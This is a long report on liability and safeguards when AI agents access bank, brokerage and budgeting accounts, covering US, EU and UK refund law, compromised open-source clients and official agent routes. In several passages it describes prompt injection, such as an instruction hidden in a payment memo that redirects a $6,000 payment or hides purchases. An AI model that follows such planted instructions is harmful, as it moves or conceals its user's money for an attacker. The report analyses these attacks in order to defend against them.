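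The customer could be better off if the agent had paid by credit card. Customers can dispute a card purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed, no matter who placed the order. That wouldn't help with a deposit meant for a roofer but sent to a landlord by bank transfer.

If an attacker hides an instruction in a payment memo, and the agent follows it and sends the attacker $6,000, lawyers disagree about who should bear the loss. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, lists the compromised agent among the questions that current law leaves open. The vendor Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November.

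The bank's best argument is that the customer chose to give the agent a login, and the agent then exceeded its authority. The customer can reply that the attacker made the transfer, using the agent as a tool, and had no authority from anyone. In one CFPB example that supports the customer, a fraudster hacks into someone's phone and pays from its mobile wallet. The transfer is unauthorized even though the phone's owner had set up the wallet and entered the card details.

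When a stranger uses a memo to take control of an agent that can reach the account, the customer probably has a better argument than the bank. As in a hack, a stranger controls the software and the customer gets nothing out of it. The bank could argue that this isn't a hack because the agent was built to read memos and nobody broke into anything, but that distinction seems thin. Until a court or the CFPB decides, a bank can refuse the refund and leave the customer to sue. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America said in October it was limiting agents while it worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, which suggests that the bank doesn't consider the law settled.

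In the last version, the customer had phoned the bank a week earlier to withdraw the agent's permission, but the agent sent the $6,000 anyway. If a company runs the agent on its own servers, the bank has to refund the full amount, because the exception for a furnished login ends when the customer gives notice. Customers can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and it counts even if they call the wrong number. Deleting the token from a laptop or canceling the agent's subscription doesn't count, because the bank receives no notice. The answer is less certain when the agent runs on the customer's own computer. A bank could argue that a customer who withdrew the agent's permission but left it running made the transfer themselves.

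### Proving what the customer wanted

The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. That will often be hard, because the evidence may be in a chat between the customer and the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a conference session where panelists discussed how banks could verify what a customer had delegated to an agent.

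Meta and an industry coalition have proposed one approach in a white paper. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* outlines how a record of the customer's intent and a restricted credential would define an agent's authority. If the record said "pay the roofer $6,000", both sides could see that a payment to the landlord exceeded that authority. But the customer would still bear the loss, because under the current commentary the bank doesn't have to pay when an agent exceeds its authority. Better records would mainly help victims of hijacked agents, who could show that the instruction came from somebody else.

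After a complaint, a bank normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take 45 days, or 90 in some cases, if it provisionally returns the money. The CFPB has penalized a bank for automatically rejecting disputes when the customer had paid the same merchant before. By the same reasoning, a bank shouldn't reject a claim only because the transfer came from the customer's usual laptop, since a malicious package would run on that same laptop.

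### Brokerage accounts

Regulation E doesn't cover transfers made mainly to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If a thief sells a Robinhood customer's shares, or an AI agent sells them by mistake, the $50 limit doesn't apply. The regulation also excludes most individual retirement accounts, because they are held in a trust or similar arrangement. It does cover card purchases from a brokerage account, and may well cover a thief's withdrawal of cash by ACH.

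The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) steps in when a member brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. It replaces up to $500,000 per customer, of which up to $250,000 can be cash. It doesn't cover the loss if a hacker empties an account at a brokerage that hasn't failed, though many investors assume it would. It also never covers losses from falling share prices.

Customers therefore depend largely on the brokerages' own guarantees:

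- Schwab promises to cover losses from unauthorized activity, but treats anything done by someone with whom the customer shared a login as authorized.
- Fidelity reimburses unauthorized activity that happens through no fault of the customer, and excludes people to whom the customer gave access.
- Robinhood covers direct losses from unauthorized activity, again provided that the customer wasn't at fault.

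All three guarantees are voluntary promises, so the brokerage can attach conditions that Regulation E would not allow, including one about the customer's fault. The guarantees may still be generous to an ordinary phishing victim. But if a malicious dependency copied the settings file that holds a robinhood-mcp user's login, Robinhood could argue that the customer had been careless. None of the guarantees was written with that situation in mind, and customers should not expect any of them to cover an agent's bad trade.

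A customer whose claim fails can still turn to state commercial law, which generally requires a broker to restore securities it transferred on an unauthorized order. However, customer agreements usually treat any order placed with the right login as the customer's own, and disputes normally go to arbitration.

The loss can also be difficult to calculate. If an agent wrongly sells $6,000 of shares and the price rises 10% before the customer buys them back, the loss is $600 plus any tax on the sale. Thieves can also profit without withdrawing anything. In 2025, criminals hijacked brokerage accounts in Japan and used them to push up the price of little-traded shares that they owned themselves. Ten brokerages agreed to compensate victims at least in part, regardless of their terms. US brokerages might do the same after a large theft, but a lone user of an unofficial client would have much less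 influence.

### When only data is lost

If a malicious Monarch client copies a family's transactions and the thief does nothing else, nobody owes the family a refund. Regulation E covers transfers of money, and the brokerages' guarantees cover money and securities. US federal courts also require concrete harm before they award damages, and the risk of future fraud is usually not enough. Customers whose agent deletes years of budgeting records are in a similar position, since Monarch can't undo the agent's changes.

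European data-protection law is more generous in principle, because it allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can qualify. But the claim must be against a person or organization responsible for handling the data. When a package steals the data from the user's own laptop, the responsible party is mainly the thief, since the maintainer of a hijacked client never held the data and the bank sent it to what looked like its own customer.

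If a thief later uses the data to take money, who pays depends on how they do it. An ACH debit made with a stolen account number is unauthorized, and the customer owes nothing if they report it in time. The same is true of a transfer the thief makes after phoning the customer, quoting last week's purchases to sound like the bank, and getting them to read out a login code. But if the caller persuades the customer to send the money themselves, a US bank normally doesn't have to refund it. Stolen transaction data makes that kind of call more convincing, so a loss of data can lead to the type of theft the law covers least.

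### Refunds in the EU and the UK

Under PSD2, the EU's payments directive, a bank has to refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 under the UK's version. They owe nothing if they couldn't have noticed the theft of their login before the payment, as would be the case for most victims of a malicious package. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

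Unlike US law, the directive can make a grossly negligent customer bear the whole loss. Its example of gross negligence is keeping the codes for approving payments next to the card, where others can easily find them. Under the US commentary, nearly the same behavior does not affect the customer's liability. A settings file that contains a bank username, password and authenticator secret closely resembles the directive's example. A European customer who loses €6,000 through such a file might therefore bear nothing, €50 or the full €6,000, depending on how a court or ombudsman views the file.

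Two rules make it harder for the bank to make the customer pay by claiming gross negligence. The bank has to prove the negligence, and a record showing that someone used the correct login isn't necessarily enough. If the bank didn't ask for two proofs of identity before the payment, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A thief with only a stolen session would normally need a fresh approval to make a payment, so the bank would have to explain why it let the payment through without one. A thief with the authenticator secret might be able to produce the second proof of identity.

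Customers must also follow the terms for using their login, as long as those terms are fair and proportionate. Using an unofficial client may breach them, but the customer loses the refund only if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent and led to the loss. People who use a licensed payment company are better off, because the bank refunds them first and then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault.

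European law doesn't clearly protect customers from an agent's own mistakes. A payment is authorized if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank, and a customer who lets an agent approve payments will find it hard to argue that they didn't consent.

The UK has gone further for people who are tricked into making payments themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of these scams up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The sending bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. It is unclear whether the scheme covers a hijacked agent, because the attacker deceived the software and not the person. But a bank that called the payment authorized would have to argue, awkwardly, that the agent acted as the customer when it paid but not when it was deceived. The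 EU's planned payments regulation would add refunds for customers tricked by criminals posing as their bank.

### Can the maintainer or the registry be made to pay?

The bank or customer that first bears the loss may want to recover it from someone else. The thief is liable, but is usually hard to find and may be in another country.

An honest maintainer whose package is hijacked is easier to find than the hijacker, but is unlikely to be held liable. Open-source licenses normally provide the software "as is" and exclude liability for damages. US courts are also reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. A disclaimer wouldn't protect a maintainer who deliberately stole from users, but the victims would still struggle to recover their money.

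The EU's new Product Liability Directive expands manufacturers' liability for software but changes little for volunteers. It treats software as a product and applies to products sold or supplied from December 9, 2026. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Charging for the client, or collecting users' personal data in return for it, could end the exemption. Even then, the directive covers injuries, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted personal files, but not purely financial losses, such as €6,000 lost from a bank account.

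The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and most of its duties start in December 2027. It exempts non-commercial open-source software. Organizations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. The exemptions are sensible, because many volunteers would stop publishing if one stolen password could bankrupt them. But they leave users of free clients without the protection that buyers of commercial software will have.

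Victims are also unlikely to recover money from package registries. PyPI and npm disclaim responsibility for what other people upload. US law largely shields online services from liability for content that others provide, although courts have rarely considered malicious packages. In the EU, a registry can become liable if it knows that a package is illegal and doesn't act quickly. PyPI responded quickly to the LiteLLM attack, so its response would be hard to criticize. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting open-source packages also doesn't count as supplying them commercially.

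### Can the agent company be made to pay?

The agent company has far more money, but its terms limit how much a customer can recover. Recent versions of OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is more. Anthropic's cap has been similar but counts only six months. A customer who pays $20 a month and loses $6,000 would recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and only after proving that the company was at fault. European consumer law limits such clauses.

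Participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's meeting doubted that many customers would sue. A claim may cost more than it could recover, and the terms often require arbitration and rule out class actions. They thought regulators might have a better case if an agent company misled customers, for example by hiding that a merchant was paying it. Chargeflow reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that it was too early for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame.

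A few agent companies might have to refund customers themselves. Regulation E's definition of a financial institution includes any company that gives a customer an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers. A company that runs a hosted agent with its own login and payment service could meet that definition, and would then have to investigate errors much as a bank does. Anthropic probably doesn't meet it when someone connects Claude Desktop to a bank client written by a volunteer, because Anthropic supplies the model and not the transfer service. These duties would also do little for a customer whose agent misread an instruction, since the exception for exceeded authority would still apply.

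Lawsuits seem likely because so many questions remain open. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer-protection law. Until courts rule, the losses probably fall as follows.

| Loss | Who bears it in the United States | Who bears it in the EU and the UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief empties a bank account with a stolen login | The bank, apart from $50 or $500 and any transfers after the 60-day deadline | The bank, apart from up to €50 or £35; the customer if grossly negligent |
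| The agent misreads an instruction and pays the wrong person | The customer | Probably the customer |
| The agent follows an attacker's hidden instruction | Disputed; the customer has the better argument for a refund | Disputed |
| The agent pays after the customer has told the bank to stop it | The bank; less certain if the agent runs on the customer's computer | The bank, unless the customer acted fraudulently |
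| The customer is tricked into sending the money personally | Usually the customer | UK: usually the banks, up to £85,000; EU: usually the customer for now |
| A thief trades in a brokerage account | The brokerage, if the customer meets the conditions of its guarantee; otherwise often the customer | Depends on the brokerage's contract and national law |
| The agent makes a bad trade | The customer | Usually the customer |
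| A thief copies financial data but takes no money | The customer | The customer, unless an organization mishandled the data |
| The agent deletes budgeting records | The customer | Usually the customer; possibly the maker of defective commercial software |

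## Which safeguards and official routes reduce the risk?

The strongest protection comes from limits that a bank, brokerage or budgeting app enforces on its own servers, because they still apply when the client is malicious or an attacker controls the agent. Measures on the user's own computer also help, but each stops only some attacks. The table compares how well the options protect against the four kinds of package compromise and against prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a payment memo.

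| Safeguard | Hostile fork | Hostile maintainer | Hijacked release | Lookalike name | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with checksums | No | Yes, until the next update | Yes, until the next update | No | No |
| Waiting a week for new releases | No | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Signed provenance | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| System keyring | No | No | Partly | No | No |
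| Isolating the client | Protects other files only | Protects other files only | Protects other files only | Protects other files only | Partly |
| Limiting network destinations | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Rarely |
| Read-only tools in the client | No | No | No | No | Stops most changes |
| Read-only token from the institution | Stops changes, not copying | Stops changes, not copying | Stops changes, not copying | Stops changes, not copying | Stops changes |
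| Approval in the institution's own app | Stops unapproved orders | Stops unapproved orders | Stops unapproved orders | Stops unapproved orders | Stops unapproved orders |

### Controlling which code gets installed

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a program needs and a checksum for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its checksum. Naming only the main package's version is weaker, because someone who asked for robinhood-mcp 0.1.2 could still get a newer version of robin_stocks, the package that handles the password.

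With a lockfile, users wouldn't have received the malicious releases of aiocpa or LiteLLM unless they updated during the attack. But a lockfile doesn't help anyone choose a package, so a user who had locked lotusbail would have got the same malware every time. A lockfile also covers only the files that the installer downloads, so it wouldn't have detected the change when the Polymarket package replaced itself during installation.

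Even a careful project can make its lockfile easy to bypass. The instructions for mikelane's *monarch mcp*, the Monarch server written in Rust, begin with a one-line command that downloads and immediately runs an installer for the latest release. Another command installs the server from Rust's package registry but ignores the lockfile unless the user adds an option.

Waiting a week before taking a new release would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, telnyx and aiocpa, all of which PyPI blocked within about a day. Some installers, including uv for Python and pnpm for JavaScript, can enforce such a wait. The wait works because security companies scan new packages automatically, whether or not any user installs them. A week's wait wouldn't have stopped lotusbail, which was available for six months.

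The same delay holds back security fixes. It is also hard to stick to when Monarch has just changed its login and the only working client was released an hour ago.

Signed provenance is a verifiable record of where a release came from. On PyPI, it can link a file to a public code repository and the automated process that built the file. It does not prove that the publisher is honest. The attacker behind lotusbail could have published it with valid provenance that correctly identified the attacker's own repository.

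Provenance is more useful when someone steals a publishing token. The telnyx attackers uploaded straight to PyPI, so an installer that required a provenance record from the project's usual release process would have rejected their files. The same requirement would have forced the aiocpa maintainer to put the malicious code in the public repository or its build process, where a reader might have found it. But Python's standard installer doesn't check these records by default, and many clients don't have any. An attacker who took over the repository could also produce a valid record.

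### Protecting the session and the data

The system keyring encrypts saved secrets and keeps them out of ordinary files, so malware that searches a computer for passwords in text files won't find them. But a client has to read its own session, so a malicious client or dependency can read it too. On a Mac, permission to read the keyring entry usually belongs to the Python program rather than to one script, so other scripts that use the same copy of Python can request the session. Mikelane's server saves the session in a file instead of the keyring. Only the user's account can open the file, which keeps out other people on the computer but not other programs the user runs.

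Isolating the client in a container, a virtual machine or a separate computer protects the user's other passwords and documents. It can't protect the account the client uses, because the client needs that account's logged-in session. Isolation can also cause new problems. According to mikelane's documentation, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork runs MCP servers in a virtual machine that can't reach an MCP server on the user's computer. To use that server with Cowork, the user would have to make it available over a network, which is risky unless access requires a login.

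Limiting where a client can send data is the user's best defense against data theft. A Monarch client needs to contact Monarch's servers and almost no others. With that limit, aiocpa couldn't have sent credentials to Telegram, and ccxt-mexc-futures couldn't have sent orders to its fake exchange. Lotusbail couldn't have sent out the data it copied, but it could still have linked the attacker's device, because that request went to WhatsApp.

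Few people have such a limit at home, because setting one up for a single Python program takes some skill. An agent company can do it for all its users. According to Meta (2026), each Muse user gets a separate machine in the cloud, where a second program, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Passwords stay in storage that Muse can't read. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel asks the user when it finds no policy that allows the action, but adds that people still have to trust Meta.

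Network limits rarely stop prompt injection, because the harmful request may go to a permitted destination. In the earlier payment memo example, the request to hide a shop's purchases would have gone to Monarch.

### What read-only design can and can't do

Mikelane's server contains no code for payments, transfers or deletions. It can change a transaction's category, tags or notes, and it rejects any other edit. The developer says it can't move money "by construction", since nobody can switch on a tool that doesn't exist. This is better than a setting that hides tools, which a user might get wrong. The memo attack would fail because the server has no tool for creating rules. None of robcerda's 67 tools moves money either, so for a Monarch user, the lack of delete functions in Mikelane's server is probably a more important safeguard than the lack of payment functions.

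The server also splits edits into two steps. One tool proposes new categories, and another applies them after the user agrees. But the server receives only the agent's request, so it can't verify whether the user agreed or the model followed a planted instruction. The program that runs the agent has to get the user's confirmation.

These limits apply only to the unmodified server. As with robcerda's read-only mode, the saved session still has full read and write access, so a thief or a malicious dependency could use it to delete records.

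YNAB, the budgeting app, offers both a weak and a strong form of read-only access. The unofficial server *mcp-ynab* (2026) gives the model only tools that read data, but the personal access token it keeps in the system keyring has full read and write access. According to YNAB, such a token never expires, although the user can revoke it. If a malicious dependency used the token to change the budget, YNAB's server would accept the request.

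A program that connects to YNAB through OAuth can ask for a read-only token instead. YNAB's server then refuses any change sent with that token, no matter which software sends it. This limit is stronger because the attacker doesn't control the server that enforces it. The token expires after two hours, though some apps can renew it without asking the user again.

Limits on payments and trades also reduce the risk. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises businesses and public services to cap amounts and ask the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible. A cap works even when an attacker controls an agent whose signature and permissions are all valid, or when an agent won't identify itself.

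Defaults matter too, because most people keep them. According to PocketSmith's *MCP Server* page, the budgeting app's official server has a full mode with 66 tools and a read-only mode with 40, each with its own kind of token. Full access takes one click in Claude's or ChatGPT's directory, while read-only access requires manual setup. PocketSmith recommends full access for most people. Monarch's official connector starts in read-only mode, which is the better default for a product that people mostly use to ask questions.

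### Official routes compared

| Route | What the agent can do | Approval | How to cut it off | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood trading | Read all accounts; trade in one separate account | The customer can let the agent trade without asking | Disconnect it in the app | Money in the separate account; data on every account |
| Robinhood virtual card | Buy things up to a limit the customer sets | Optional for each purchase | Delete the card | Money up to the limit |
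| Scalable Capital | Read only, restricted or full access; no payments | Required for every order, in Scalable's own app | Switch off agent access | Portfolio data; bad orders that the customer approves |
| YNAB's official server | Not stated in YNAB's API documentation | Not stated there | Revoke its access | Budget data, and the budget itself if the server allows changes |
| Grasshopper Bank | List accounts, transactions, documents and scheduled transfers | None for each request; the listed tools only read | Remove the connector | Account data and documents |
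| Poppy | Read or write, within the company's limits | The customer chooses the access at sign-in | The customer or the company revokes it | Whatever the chosen access allows |

Robinhood limits how much an agent can lose by having it trade in a separate account. A customer with $80,000 at Robinhood who moves $2,000 into that account risks roughly $2,000 on bad trades. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* first listed ten tools, including ones for placing and cancelling orders but none for withdrawing money. According to the *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can still see the balances, positions, account numbers and order history of every account the customer has at Robinhood, not just the one it trades in.

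It's less clear who has to approve trades. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises approvals on by default, but Finder reports that the feature is still rolling out. The overview warns that an outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. The virtual card is simpler, because the customer sets the spending limit at Robinhood and the agent can't raise it.

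People can also reach Robinhood's official server through volunteer code. Hemanth.HM's *agenthood*, a trading agent on PyPI, lets users cap the size of each order and list the shares it may buy. These checks guard against the model's mistakes, but a malicious version of agenthood could skip them. Robinhood would still restrict its trades to the separate account, whereas a malicious version of robin_stocks could trade in any of the customer's accounts. Agenthood's sample settings also send requests to AI models through two other companies, OpenRouter and Groq, whose terms then apply to the data. PyPI lists no provenance for agenthood's release.

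Scalable Capital, the German bank and investment platform, has the strongest approval step of these routes. Its *Agentic Investing* page says customers approve orders in Scalable's own app, which neither the agent nor a malicious client controls. The same approval step applies to savings plans, and customers can deposit or withdraw money only through Scalable's app and website, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. Scalable also publishes an official command-line program, so people who want to write scripts don't need an unofficial client.

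People can still approve a bad order. According to Techlicious, Anthropic says users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and warns that people stop paying attention. Most of those requests may have been sensible, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve something harmful. But an investor who confirms twenty small orders a week could easily miss one that a planted instruction had changed.

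Interactive Brokers, a large US brokerage, connects Claude or ChatGPT to the customer's existing account and advertises that customers don't have to fund a separate one. This suits people who already have their savings there. But without a separate account, the loss isn't capped at the amount deposited in it, so the brokerage has to limit the agent through its permissions.

YNAB runs an official MCP server and restricts competing ones. It doesn't approve outside programs that connect AI assistants to its users' data, and each of those programs can get OAuth tokens for only 25 people besides its owner. YNAB says this is because its terms forbid apps that duplicate its products, which is more a commercial reason than a security one. A popular volunteer server therefore has to ask users for personal tokens that give it full access. Users with some programming skill may be able to avoid granting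 full access by registering their own OAuth app and requesting read-only access, since the limit doesn't count the owner.

Some smaller US banks are more welcoming to agents than JPMorgan is. Yang writes in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that the choice of bank will make a big difference to people who want an agent to manage their money. One such bank is Grasshopper, a digital bank that mainly serves businesses. Anthropic's *Grasshopper Bank* page lists six tools, all for reading data, so an agent can see scheduled transfers but has no tool for making one. It can also see the customer's linked accounts at other banks, so a leak could expose data from those accounts too.

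### An agent that identifies itself

Poppy, short for Personal Agent Protocol, is a shared standard for agents that deal with companies. Sierra, which makes AI customer service software, and Meta announced it on October 6, 2026. A company publishes a small file on its website that tells agents how to connect. According to the protocol's site, the customer then signs in on the company's page and chooses whether the agent may read, make changes or both. Either the customer or the company can end the agent's access later.

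This would give banks a way to know that an agent is connecting and which customer it acts for, which they lacked in October. It could also make stolen tokens less useful. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a developer kit for an early draft. The kit ties each token to a secret key that the agent holds, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it, though malware on the agent's machine might copy the key as well. The kit also has an extension in which the company proposes an important action and the customer approves that exact version, which would help if a planted instruction changed the payee.

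In October, poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) listed only two permissions, read-only and write access, with finer limits planned for later. With a single write permission, a bank customer can't let an agent pay existing bills while preventing it from adding payees. If a company allows it, an agent can also sign in with the customer's email and password, a practice banks are trying to end.

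Poppy is also very new. Lane (2026), in *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, counts four drafts in its first month. Version 1.0 came out in November. Sierra says that every Shopify store publishes a Poppy file and that Muse looks for one on each site it visits. But PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that on November 17, three Shopify stores and Mercury, which offers banking to startups, still had files for version 0.4. An agent that supports only version 1.0 can't use those files. Signed approvals and payments tied to those approvals were still on the roadmap.

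The launch partners for Sierra's Personal Agent Protocol include Walmart, Stripe and the mortgage company Rocket, but no large bank or brokerage. Stripe and Shopify also belong to a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). Companies decide which agents to admit, so a bank could accept Muse and refuse a program that one volunteer maintains. A protocol can also establish which agents get access without establishing who is responsible for their mistakes (Neely, 2026, *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*).

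### Does blocking push people to unofficial clients?

The Poppy site argues that when companies block agents, they put more effort into avoiding detection. Robinhood (2026) made a related point when it opened its official route, promising customers access without "the workarounds or unofficial APIs holding you back elsewhere". Both are promoting the alternative, and neither offers data.

Nobody appears to have measured how many people switched to an unofficial client after the October blocks. It is plausible that some did, since volunteers were writing Robinhood clients ten years before agents had an official route. But those clients show a demand for automation that existed before anyone blocked AI agents.

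About 50,000 of Robinhood's roughly 14 million active users tried its official route in the first month, according to Finance Magnates' *Scalable Capital Rolls Out AI Agent Integration for Portfolio Analysis and Trading*. Many of them may never have used an unofficial client, so the figure doesn't show how many people switched from one. A better test would compare downloads of the unofficial Monarch clients before, during and after the pause in Monarch's own connector, although automated downloads would make the result less clear.

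Volunteers keep building their own clients after a company offers an official route, but the route can make those clients much less dangerous. The best available evidence is the software they have built. Both mcp-ynab and agenthood use the company's own interface and don't need the account password. However, YNAB's restrictions leave people who use volunteer-built clients with the more powerful kind of token. Blocking unofficial clients probably pushes some determined customers toward riskier software, but how many is unknown.

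### What each party can do

Users should choose an official read-only connection where one exists. If they want an agent to trade, they should give it a separate account with a small balance. Robinhood's agreement for its agent warns customers not to deposit more than they are "prepared to lose". Anyone who still needs an unofficial client should install it from a lockfile, avoid giving it the authenticator secret, and run it in isolation from their other files. When they stop using it, they should end its session in the service's settings.

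Maintainers can put exact versions in their installation instructions, publish with provenance and leave out functions that their users don't need. They can also mark abandoned packages as archived on PyPI. A notice on hammem's monarchmoney page would take a few minutes to add and might prevent thousands of weekly downloads of code that reportedly no longer works.

Agent companies are best placed to limit which network destinations agents can reach and to make agents wait before installing new packages, because they can set both for all users at once. They should also keep passwords away from the model and ask for approval only when an action has real consequences, so that users get few enough requests to read each one.

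Only the institutions can limit what a stolen token does. They would help most by letting individuals create read-only tokens for their own software, with an expiry date and a list of connected programs in the account settings. YNAB already lets individuals create and revoke personal tokens, but it would need to add a read-only option and an expiry date. For trades and payments, banks and brokerages could ask for approval in their own apps, as Scalable does. An official route also has to cover the accounts people want to use, or customers with a retirement account at Robinhood will still have a reason to install pyhood.
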